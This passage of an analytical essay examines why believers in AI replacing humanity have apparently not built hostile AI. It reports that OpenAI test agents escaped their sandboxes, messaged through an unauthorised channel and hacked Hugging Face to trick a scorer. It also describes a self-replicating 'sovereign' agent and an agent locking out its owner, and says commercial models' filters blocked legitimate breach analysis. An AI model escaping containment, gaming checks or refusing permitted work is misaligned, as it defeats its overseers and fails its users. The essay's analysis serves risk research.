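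It is doubtful that an agent came up with the manifesto unprompted. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that flaws in the site let people post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the result is about 0.2, which suggests a timer. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average, but the result is well over 1, which suggests that a person repeatedly prompted the agent.

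Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to measure, 15 percent looked autonomous and 55 percent looked human-influenced. Li traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

Timing alone is weak evidence, because a person can post on a regular schedule and a faulty server can make an agent's posts irregular. But a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88 percent had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall. This supports Li's reading, since agents whose owners were paying close attention would come back first.

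Even if an agent did write the manifesto on its own, nobody had built it to do that. Moltbook's agents were mostly personal assistants that handled tasks such as calendars and purchases, and no one is known to have given one the means to carry out a purge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* relays a more alarming story, in which an agent with the goal of saving the environment locked its owner out of his accounts until he unplugged it. A reader asked whether there was convincing evidence that this had happened. If it did, the owner had wanted help with the environment and had not meant to create an agent he couldn't control.

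Automaton, which appeared in February 2026, is the candidate nearest to step 4, because its creator wants it to operate independently of people. The creator, who uses the name Sigil, published the code for a "sovereign" AI agent that is supposed to pay for its own computing, improve itself and make copies of itself, with no human operator. If it runs out of money, it stops running.

But an agent that needs no operator won't necessarily resist people who want to switch it off. Automaton's stated purpose is to earn enough to cover its own running costs, so it depends on people as customers. Sigil was also buying servers to host such agents, and whoever owns a server can turn it off. The greater risk is probably that someone else will alter the code, since anyone can copy it. A version that its maker designed to evade deletion, and released without caring what it did to people, would meet the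 first two conditions of the test, but no such version has come to light.

### Harmful models that fail the test

Some developers make badly behaved AI on purpose without wanting it to harm anyone. In September 2026, *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the company was testing how badly such a model could behave. Safety researchers need bad models to check whether their tests detect the problem, much as the makers of a medical test need samples from sick patients. Such a model may have dangerous abilities, but its makers intend to study it and keep it contained. A successionist could use this kind of research as cover, and outsiders would have trouble noticing until the model left the laboratory.

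Hobbyists and security researchers also alter open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. The altered models obey their users more readily than the originals did. They may help with a murder mystery or a fraudulent email, but they don't pursue a plan of their own against humanity. People often have good reasons to want fewer refusals. After a break-in in July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

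Since 2023, criminals have bought chatbots such as WormGPT to write scam emails and malicious code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) names cyberattacks as the main current concern about malicious use of AI agents. The sellers of these tools want subscribers and their customers want money or secrets, so both groups depend on other people staying alive and keeping their savings online.

### The prediction that someone would release a rogue AI

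Dan Hendrycks warned about ideological motives before his 2026 essay on the insider threat. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that people would have several reasons to set AIs loose. One was accelerationism, which they found alarmingly common among leading researchers. Besides Page and Sutton, they quoted the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said that humans would not remain "the crown of creation" and that this was okay. They were also concerned about psychopaths, workers who had lost their livelihoods to automation, and people so attached to chatbots that they wanted to free them.

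Their argument gets much of its force from numbers, because when many people have access to a dangerous technology, only one of them has to misuse it. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of releasing a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For example, if a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using them this way, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows *p*, and quotations from famous scientists are a poor guide to it. Schmidhuber's remark expresses acceptance, which gives him no reason to release anything. An accelerationist has a practical reason not to, because a rampage by a half-capable agent would probably bring the restrictions he opposes. People who want to free a beloved chatbot are more plausible candidates, but they would expect it to be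 kind.

The paper presented ChaosGPT as a warning and said that it had bypassed the safety filters of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. But The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, and its helper's refusal to research weapons suggests that some of the safety training was working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a later paper by Hendrycks and two co-authors, called such demonstrations "impotent" but maintained that one person with a capable agent without safeguards could cause a loss of control.

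The technical half of the prediction has held up better than the half about motives. Public models can now copy themselves in tests, but in the three and a half years since the 2023 paper, no one is known to have released a capable agent because they believed AI should replace humanity. This is only slight evidence against the prediction so far, because the available models were too weak to be worth releasing for most of that period, and people with the motive have had the means for only a matter of months.

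### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face did involve capable agents acting outside human control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, chiefly one it used only for internal research. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents got out of their isolated test environments, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

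METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message channel and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get round, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

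By the three-part test, this case is almost the reverse of ChaosGPT. The agents had significant means, but no person had given them a hostile aim. OpenAI says "no human directed" their conduct, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that the company did not know about the attack. OpenAI faces lawsuits and so has an interest in saying this, but the outside investigators took no payment, and the agents' reasoning fits the same explanation. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, also said he believed there was no malicious intent.

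The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it cannot rule out that someone at the company was careless because they didn't mind the risk. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. This looks like a large organisation failing to pass on information, and there is no evidence that anyone's views on succession played a part.

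Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into websites without being told to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Developers with ordinary aims have therefore produced far more harmful autonomous behaviour than anyone known to be hostile to humanity.

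These accidents also make a deliberate release harder to recognise. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and found out only when OpenAI came forward five days later. Someone who had released an agent on purpose would have kept quiet or claimed that it had escaped. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to use public information to detect AI outside human control, points out that investigators designed their existing methods for human adversaries such as criminals and states. The study covers AI that no person is directing. An agent whose maker sets it loose and walks away would fall partly into both categories, and investigators would have to infer the maker's intentions from whatever he left behind.

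### What finding nothing is worth

How much the absence of a known project should reassure anyone depends on how many such projects would be visible. As an illustration, suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent probability that a serious project exists somewhere. Let *m* be the share of such projects that would leave no public trace. If the observer's search finds every trace and raises no false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

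0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

If 60 percent of projects would leave no trace, the estimate falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent. If only 20 percent would, it falls to about 5 percent. But if the search also overlooks half of the other 80 percent, the observer misses 60 percent of projects in all, and the estimate falls only to about 13 percent.

Amateur projects are easier to rule out than well-funded ones. ChaosGPT's creator made a video, and Sigil put the code for Automaton online and invited contributions. People who work alone often need volunteers, advice or an audience, and those who rent a company's model leave records with that company. A well-funded group can buy its own computers, hire staff under confidentiality agreements and describe its work as ordinary AI research, which it would resemble from the outside. Such a group would also be more dangerous, because it could afford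 more and better models.

Using a single figure for *m* hides this difference. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 20 percent consists of a 15 percent chance of an amateur project and a 5 percent chance of a well-funded one, and that only one of them can exist. If 10 percent of amateur projects and 95 percent of well-funded ones would leave no trace, finding nothing reduces the chance of an amateur project to about 1.7 percent. The chance of a well-funded project rises slightly, to about 5.5 percent, because the search would probably have found an amateur project but would almost always miss a well-funded one. The total falls to about 7 percent, but most of that is now the chance of a well-funded project, which is the more dangerous kind.

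However, secrecy becomes harder as a group grows, since any member may have second thoughts or talk to a journalist. If each member independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of staying secret for three years is about 74 percent for a group of five and 5 percent for a group of 50. A small project with a rich backer would therefore be the hardest to rule out, especially if AI agents did the work that would otherwise require more employees.

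## Telling apart the reasons why believers do not build

At least seven reasons could explain why professed successionists have apparently not built hostile AI. The belief may express a person's identity or relieve distress. People may adopt it to justify work they already do. Believers may want a worthy successor, which needs careful design, or expect succession to come without their help. They may lack money, skill or computing power, or fear death, the law or disgrace. Or some may be building hostile AI in secret.

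These reasons lead to different forecasts of what believers will do if one person with ordinary skills and a modest income can make and run an agent capable of serious harm. Someone who lacks only computing power will start building, but someone who praises succession to seem interesting in company will just keep talking about it. Several reasons can apply to the same person, so removing one may not lead him to build.

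### How well attitudes predict acts

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether the businesses would accept Chinese guests, more than 90 percent of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have served the couple, but the result started decades of research on how well people's attitudes predict what they do.

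Stephen Kraus pooled 88 studies in a 1995 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, put the classic reviews, including Kraus's, at about 0.30, and got the same figure from newer meta-analyses covering 426 studies. If attitudes and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60 percent of people who view an act more favourably than average also do it more than average, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Intentions predict behaviour somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.42. Both correlations partly reflect people carrying on as before, and they fall to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions once researchers take past behaviour into account.

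In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described attitudes and behaviors by their target, action, context and time. They concluded from the published research that an attitude and a behavior are strongly related only when at least their target and action match. For example, EBSCO's *Attitude-behavior consistency* advises researchers to predict attendance at religious services by asking about attending services instead of about religion in general. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitudes to birth control had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years, but their attitudes to using the pill in those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

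"It would be fine if AI replaced us" is more like the question about birth control in general, because it names an outcome for humanity but no action by the speaker. A question that matched the behavior would be whether the speaker would train an agent to evade shutdown this year and release it. A person could easily agree with the statement and be appalled at the idea of doing this. The strength of the attitude matters too. Conner and Norman report that people act more consistently on attitudes they hold as moral convictions, and less consistently on attitudes they feel torn about. A claimed duty to create a successor should therefore predict behavior better than cheerful acceptance does.

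Correlations cannot show that an intention causes an act, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, enough to put the average treated person ahead of about 64 percent of the untreated group. Stronger intentions probably do not account for all of the change in behaviour, since Conner and Norman note that in 15 further experiments the treatments barely changed intentions, by 0.07, but still changed behaviour by 0.20.

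*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared many ways of changing what people do. Programmes aimed at general attitudes multiplied the odds of the desired behaviour by about 1.35 on average, while programmes that made the behaviour easier, for example by putting vaccination sites closer to people, multiplied them by almost 5. Difficulty also weakens the link between attitudes and behaviour. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between the two when difficulty and social pressure were average. The correlation fell to 0.30 when difficulty and pressure were both higher, presumably because pressure makes people behave alike whatever they think.

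These results suggest that believers would act more consistently with their beliefs if hostile AI were easier to build. But the studies covered behaviours such as exercise, recycling and condom use, which many people engage in and few consider monstrous. Nobody can convert a correlation from such data into the chance that a successionist will build hostile AI. Albarracín and colleagues point out that the practical meaning of an odds ratio depends on how common the behaviour already was. If one person in a million would commit an act, a belief that doubles the odds raises the figure to only about two in a million.

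### Beliefs that justify the work

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers why successionism spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A similar error arises when two of a person's models of the world conflict. People feel this conflict as discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the discomfort has an advantage over its rivals even if it is false.

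Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort about AI:

- People who build it know why it might end in catastrophe, but they want to be the heroes of their own stories.
- The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad.
- Extinction is dreadful to think about.
- People want to be on the winning side of history.
- Most people have learned that technology makes life better, which is hard to square with warnings that this technology may kill them.

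People then recombine existing ideas until some mixture relieves the strain. Some of these ideas make humanity seem less worth keeping, such as the claim that humans are cruel apes who have wrecked their planet. Others make AI seem a rightful heir, such as the claims that loyalty to humans is a form of bigotry and that AIs are humanity's children. Others hold that succession is unavoidable, or that it is good for the strong to replace the weak. A mixture is likely to catch on if it lets an AI developer believe that he is a hero, that history is on his side and that the future will be good.

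In Kulveit's account, people usually start the work first and adopt the belief later to make the work bearable. Most people would expect the reverse, that someone decides AI should replace humanity and then looks for a way to help. Such a believer will not start a separate project to act on his belief, because he adopted it only to feel better about the job he already had.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the essay at length. He thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and wanted three separate pieces: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an account of why it appeals to people. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples, and said he had similar worries about how belief in AI doom spreads. Another reader disagreed with Ngo, saying that people in the industry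 who openly want to replace humanity are a danger and that the essay was a brilliant analysis of how someone becomes one of them.

Other readers doubted the mechanism. One suggested that most successionists never feel the dread, because they have always assumed that progress is good and so have no tension to resolve. Another, who was sympathetic to a form of succession, said he did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit described. Someone also proposed that reasoning about values and consciousness explains much of why people hold these views. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism and that clever people can produce arguments for nearly any position in ethics. His reply gives a reason to distrust the arguments, but it doesn't show that distress led anyone to accept them.

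The strain by itself also cannot explain why one developer becomes a successionist and an equally worried colleague does not. In Kulveit's own examples, a developer under the same strain can instead tell himself that it's better for responsible people to build AGI first, that he can improve safety only from the inside, or that the risk is small. Kulveit thinks these answers are more common than successionism.

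Research on other topics makes it plausible that belief follows behaviour, but doesn't establish this for AI. Albarracín and colleagues found that behaviour correlates with general attitudes much more strongly than it responds to campaigns to change those attitudes. They suggest that people may report attitudes that rationalise what they already do. They also cite a meta-analysis of 17 samples that measured COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs and risky behaviour more than once, to see how well each predicted later changes in the other. A belief one standard deviation stronger predicted only 0.09 standard deviations more risky behaviour, and behaviour predicted later belief about as well.

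Kulveit's account fits the best-documented believers poorly. Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a superhuman successor at 17, before he had any AI work to excuse, and later changed his mind. Dan Faggella promotes worthy successors but doesn't build AI. The account may still be right about many anonymous employees.

A study could test this by asking people about succession before they join an AI company and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, approval of succession should rise after they start, especially among those who work on capabilities and take the risk seriously. If most believers already held the view when they applied, they did not adopt it to excuse the job. Kulveit also expects the strain to grow as AGI gets nearer and to be strongest among people close to its developers. A sudden increase in successionist talk at AI companies could therefore mean that more employees are frightened,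 rather than that more of them want to harm anyone.

People who already get what they need from holding the belief would have little reason to start a project of their own, even if building hostile AI became cheap. Many would lose a comfortable job if they acted on the belief. They might still become less careful at work.

### Beliefs that mark out a group

People with no AI job to justify may profess the belief to gain status. Qureshi summarises the writer Jasmine Sun's observation that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that people gain status by founding something disruptive with a slogan about replacing all human labour. Sun calls this habit vice signalling. Someone can show that he is not a doomer by saying that humans should make way for machines, without building anything.

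In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Jaron Lanier describes a harsher version, a feeling among AI researchers that ordinary people have caught a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI. Such talk divides the enlightened from the infected, which is how many groups hold together. But Lanier is an outspoken critic of these circles, and even if his description is accurate, it does not show that people talk this way in order to belong.

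This explanation would not easily account for believers who acted on the view in private. It would be good evidence of conviction if someone anonymously donated most of their savings to research on a successor, or did unpaid work for years and never mentioned it. Michael Druggan apparently lost his job at xAI because of his posts, but they are only weak evidence because he had an audience.

A person who wants attention doesn't need a working system, so making AI easier to build would mainly lead to more stunts like ChaosGPT. The user who ordered ChaosGPT to destroy humanity could rely on it to fail, but someone who gives a much more capable agent the same order as a joke may not be able to. And if admirers began to reward the first person to release an AI free of human control, the wish to belong would become a motive for building one.

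### Believers with a reason to wait

Some believers may hold back from building because they take their own view seriously. Faggella would count an unconscious machine that killed everyone as a failure, so he has to care how people build the successor. The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, an episode of Faggella's interview series, introduces Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, as one of the few public technology leaders who seem to take both AGI and its alignment seriously. This praise suggests that Faggella does not want uncontrolled AI. Bentham's Bulldog, who favours handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics, says he is also worried about amoral, profit-maximising AIs taking control of most of the world's resources.

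The work of producing a worthy successor overlaps heavily with alignment. In both cases developers have to choose values, train an AI to hold them and check that it isn't faking. The two projects differ in whom the AI should ultimately serve, but a laboratory might not reach that question for years. This explanation fits Faggella's public record better than fear or lack of money does, because he has spent years calling for international coordination rather than a faster race.

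This explanation would fail for a believer who released a capable agent without checking whether it was conscious or had good values. It also cannot account for believers with low standards, such as the researcher in New York who thought it was enough that AIs had learned from human writing.

If building AI became cheap, a careful believer would still have a reason to wait, because a lower cost would not make a hostile AI a worthier successor. But he might misjudge when the successor is ready. Kulveit argues that, where nobody moderates them, AI personas spread more easily if they claim to be conscious and win people's affection. A believer who became convinced that his chatbot was a superior being would no longer have a reason to keep it contained, and cheap building would give him the means to release it. He would probably mean well, which places him at step 4 on the scale of acts.

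Other believers may see no need to do anything, because they think that succession is coming anyway. Suppose a believer puts the probability of succession at *q* if he does nothing and at *q* + *d* if he builds. If he values succession at *V* and building would cost him *c*, he has a reason to build only if

*dV* > *c*.

If a believer thinks the probability that succession happens without him (*q*) is 0.99, then his building can raise that probability by at most 0.01 (*d*). Building is worthwhile to him only if he values succession more than 100 times as much as what he would give up to build. If he wants to help, a job at a large AI company will usually look like a better use of his time than working alone on a rented server.

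Some people who think an outcome is inevitable still work to bring it about. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. The three founded Mechanize, an ordinary business that aims to automate work, though this is a much smaller aim than replacing humanity.

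A believer may also think the large companies are building the wrong thing. They sell AI that follows instructions, and they spend money to keep it that way. Someone who agrees with Richard Sutton that AIs should grow up free, like children, might conclude that the companies are raising servants. That person would have less reason to leave succession to the companies as they got better at alignment.

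A long halt to AI development at the large companies would be the best test. If believers then started their own projects, they had probably been relying on the companies. If they had the means but did nothing for years, something else was holding them back. If building became cheap without such a halt, *c* would fall, and a believer who puts an enormous value on succession would need only a tiny *d* to justify acting. But *d* might be close to zero if the companies still seemed certain to get there first.

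### Lack of means

Until recently, nobody could have built a capable hostile AI, and that was enough to explain why none existed. Hugo de Garis wanted a godlike successor and had an institute and a custom machine, but he could not get a robot kitten to walk. Qureshi reports Sun's point that even now very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI. Conner and Norman write that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is harder. They also report a weaker link between intention and healthy behaviour among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder for someone with less money and time.

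Successionists built nothing dangerous during the decades when nobody could, so their record from that period is poor evidence of restraint. An obstacle that stops everyone makes it impossible to tell whether anything else would have stopped them.

The behavior of rich believers is the closest thing to a test of these explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks it equally likely that believers mainly lack money and that they mainly lack the wish to build. Suppose also that each rich believer has a 30 percent chance of starting a serious project under the first explanation and a 2 percent chance under the second. Neither Larry Page nor Anthony Levandowski is known to have made a serious attempt. The probability that neither would is 0.7² = 0.49 under the first explanation and 0.98² = 0.96 under the second, so the observer should lower the probability of the first explanation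 from 50 percent to about 34 percent. Even this modest change may be too large, because for most of the time these men had money, no amount of it could buy the knowledge the project needed.

The explanation that believers lack the means is becoming easier to test, since publicly available models can now copy themselves between computers in experiments. If believers have only been waiting for the means, they should begin serious attempts within a few years of the means becoming widespread. If capable models stay cheap and easy to alter for a long time and no believer makes an attempt, lack of means was not the main obstacle.

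The obstacles to building a hostile AI may not all shrink at the same time. An open-weight model spares a builder the expense of training one, and AI agents can supply much of the engineering skill. But the builder still needs computers to run the result, and someone has to pay for them or steal them. A believer who has the model and the skill could still be held back by a lack of hardware, as de Garis was by the lack of a theory.

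### Fear of death, the law and disgrace

Someone who builds an AI to kill everybody can expect it to kill him, his family and his friends. For most people that would be reason enough not to try, even if they had persuaded themselves of the idea in the abstract. This prospect restrains people less at step 4, where the builder hopes that the AI will be kind. Nobody has tested how strong the restraint is in either case, because past attempts would not have worked and so gave their builders no reason to be afraid.

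As a young man, Yudkowsky wrote that he could accept his own painful death for the sake of a superintelligence. Most people who could write that at 18 would not act on it, but it shows that a sincere believer may not consider his own death a decisive objection.

Fear of the law is easier to study. Albarracín and colleagues report that deterrence in criminal justice correlates with behaviour at between 0.22 and 0.33, which they call small to medium, and that legal and administrative sanctions in general have a negligible effect. Bans can also provoke people who resent losing their freedom. But the legal and administrative sanctions studied were mostly measures like vaccination mandates, and the prospect of life in prison for attempted mass murder is probably a stronger deterrent. Disgrace deters people earlier, since someone can lose a career over words alone, as Druggan seems to have done.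 It may keep many believers quiet without changing what they want.

If believers hold back because they fear punishment and shame, they should behave worse when nobody can identify them. A run of serious anonymous attempts would support this explanation. If believers had the means and easy anonymity and still made no attempts, that would count against it.

If hostile AI became cheap to build, believers would be less afraid of being caught, because a person working alone at home has no staff who might inform on him and perhaps no supplier with records. Their fear of dying would stay the same or grow, since the machine might now work.

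### Secret building

The last possibility is that some believers are building hostile AI in secret. Unlike the other explanations, this one is compatible with never finding anything, so no single observation can refute it. It can only become less credible gradually, as years pass without a defector, a seized computer or a botched release. Even then, a single small project would be hard to rule out.

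There is currently no positive evidence that successionists are building hostile AI in secret, and the other explanations are enough to account for what the public can see. If building became cheaper, a secret project would need fewer people and purchases, so it would be easier to hide. But cheaper building would also let clumsier builders try. If many believers are already trying, more failures should therefore come to light, even if the most careful builders become harder to find.

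### What cheap building would leave in place

When building hostile AI becomes cheap, lack of means is the only explanation that stops applying by definition. Most of the others still apply at least in part, but several depend on something that could change, such as a believer's opinion of his chatbot or his confidence in the large companies.

| Why believers do not build | Does it survive cheap building? | What should then happen |
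|---|---|---|
| The view expresses identity | Mostly | More talk and more stunts, some of which may do real damage |
| The view relieves distress | Yes | More believers as AI becomes more alarming, but few new builders |
| The view justifies existing work | Yes | Believers keep their jobs and may become less careful |
| A worthy successor needs careful design | Yes, until the believer decides that an AI is worthy | Work resembling alignment, with a risk of well-meant releases |
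| Succession is coming anyway, or the companies will bring it | Yes, while the companies seem likely to deliver the successor he wants | Little change, unless the companies halt or make AI reliably obedient |
| Lack of money, skill or computing power | No | Serious attempts within a few years |
| Fear of death | Yes, mainly at step 5 | More attempts to free AI than to destroy humanity |
| Fear of the law or disgrace | Partly | More anonymous attempts by people working alone |
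| Believers are already building in secret | Does not apply, since nothing is stopping them | More failed projects come to light, while careful ones become harder to find |

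## What people with other pro-extinction beliefs have done

Capable AI has only recently become easy to obtain and alter, so the successionists' own record is too short to show how many of them would act. Other people have approved of human extinction, or of death on a vast scale, for decades, and some of them had the means to kill. None of their beliefs matches successionism exactly, but their conduct gives a rough idea of how often such approval leads to action.

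| Case | Belief | Size | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, since 1991 | Humans should stop having children and die out, for the good of other species | Unknown | Newsletters, a website and talks | No known violence |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Armageddon was near and would purify humanity | About 10,000 members in Japan, and more in Russia | Great wealth, laboratories and trained scientists | Failed biological attacks, then a chemical attack in Tokyo that killed 13 people |
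| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | It is better not to exist | A bomber and an alleged supplier | A car bomb | The bomber dead, four people hurt and a clinic destroyed |

### A movement, a cult and a bomber

The motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out". The movement says on its home page that Earth's biosphere could return to good health if people voluntarily stopped breeding. It has wanted people to die out voluntarily since at least 1991, when its first newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, called dying out a "moral choice". It opposes killing and coercion. Its spokesman told Eugene Weekly (2008) that its chances of success were "slim and none" but that it was still a good idea.

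The movement has existed for 35 years without any known violence, so a sincere wish for humanity to end does not by itself make people dangerous. But its doctrine also specifies a method, which a member would violate by killing someone, while successionism specifies no method. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) mentions the movement in an invented story about small groups who use AI to kill everyone, in some cases to give AI a "fresh start" without humans. The movement is a weak precedent for that story, because its members have shown no interest in hurrying anyone's death.

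Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect led by the guru Shoko Asahara. According to *The Aum Shinrikyo Report*, it combined Hindu ideas with a belief in Armageddon and in a paradise on earth after humanity was purified. Its members expected to survive, so they did not want complete extinction. The sect recruited well-educated people from technical and scientific fields who were unhappy with their lives, and pressed them to cut ties with family, friends and colleagues outside the sect. By some estimates it had as much as $1 billion.

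Aum turned to violence after it failed to gain influence through elections. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how Aum set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and tried to spread disease in and around Tokyo. Nobody noticed the first attacks, and one in 1993 killed some pets and birds but injured no people. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says much of what outsiders know about this programme comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led that research, which CNAS published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011).

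The sect had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll was far smaller than the sect had hoped.

Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum. A successionist whose first hostile agent fails may likewise try again, or switch to something easier. However, few of Aum's members took part in its crimes. Japanese prosecutors charged nearly 200 people, about 2 percent of the sect's Japanese membership, and most of them had no role in the Tokyo attack. Those who did were following a leader they believed to be holy. Successionists have no such leader, and nobody can order them to act.

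On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The attack needed no leader and little money. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes it to his belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that non-existence is best. Philosophers call opposition to having children anti-natalism. Bartkus also held a more extreme view, pro-mortalism, which favours death over life.

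Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, aged 32, of supplying explosive materials to the Palm Springs bomber. Park and the bomber met in anti-natalist forums online, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Park died in federal custody weeks after his arrest, according to Straight Arrow News's *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so he will not be tried.

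KFF Health News' *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation* reports that the blast hurt four other people, that no patients were at the clinic that day and that all the embryos survived. Even the worst possible outcome would not have brought human extinction closer. Bartkus attacked a symbol of what he hated, and someone could release a hostile AI in the same spirit, without a realistic plan for replacing humanity. The Department of Justice says that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosions, so even a man with no interest in AI could find it useful for an attack.

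These cases cannot show how common violence is among people who approve of extinction, because nobody has counted those people. Two attackers would be 1 in 50,000 if 100,000 people sincerely thought it better never to exist, but 1 in 2,500 if only 5,000 did. Researchers know somewhat more about political and religious extremists, because pollsters have asked people about violence and courts have recorded who committed it.

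### Why most people with radical opinions never act

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radicalisation, the process by which people come to support or commit political violence, as two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. This model replaces the staircase that psychologists once tended to use, in which each belief leads to the next and finally to an attack.

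The base of the opinion pyramid is most people, who don't care about the cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at the base, then legal activists, then people who break the law, and at the top terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone near the top of one may be at the bottom of the other. The AI researcher in New York who was "okay" with human extinction had an extreme opinion, but as far as anyone knows he had done nothing illegal.

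The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko draw much of their evidence from jihadist violence. In polls, at least 5 percent of American Muslims thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which implies about 50,000 adults. Perhaps a few hundred had acted on that belief. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

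That figure depends on the poll's accuracy. If 500 people acted and all 50,000 meant what they said, 1 percent of believers acted. If only 10,000 meant it, 5 percent did. Most believers did nothing in either case, but if the poll overcounted them, applying the figure to successionists would make successionist belief look safer than it is.

People can also join in violence without holding radical ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko describe some who do it out of love for a friend who is already involved, for revenge or for status, and others who become involved one small step at a time. An engineer who thinks successionism is absurd might therefore help a successionist colleague release an AI out of loyalty.

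Schuurman (2020), in *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, estimates that for every person who committed terrorist violence for al-Qaeda, the IRA or a German neo-Nazi group, "hundreds if not thousands" of others with similar views did not. He notes that many people seem content to let a few comrades take the risks. Successionists can leave the work to others more comfortably than most, since large companies pay well and break no law by building AI.

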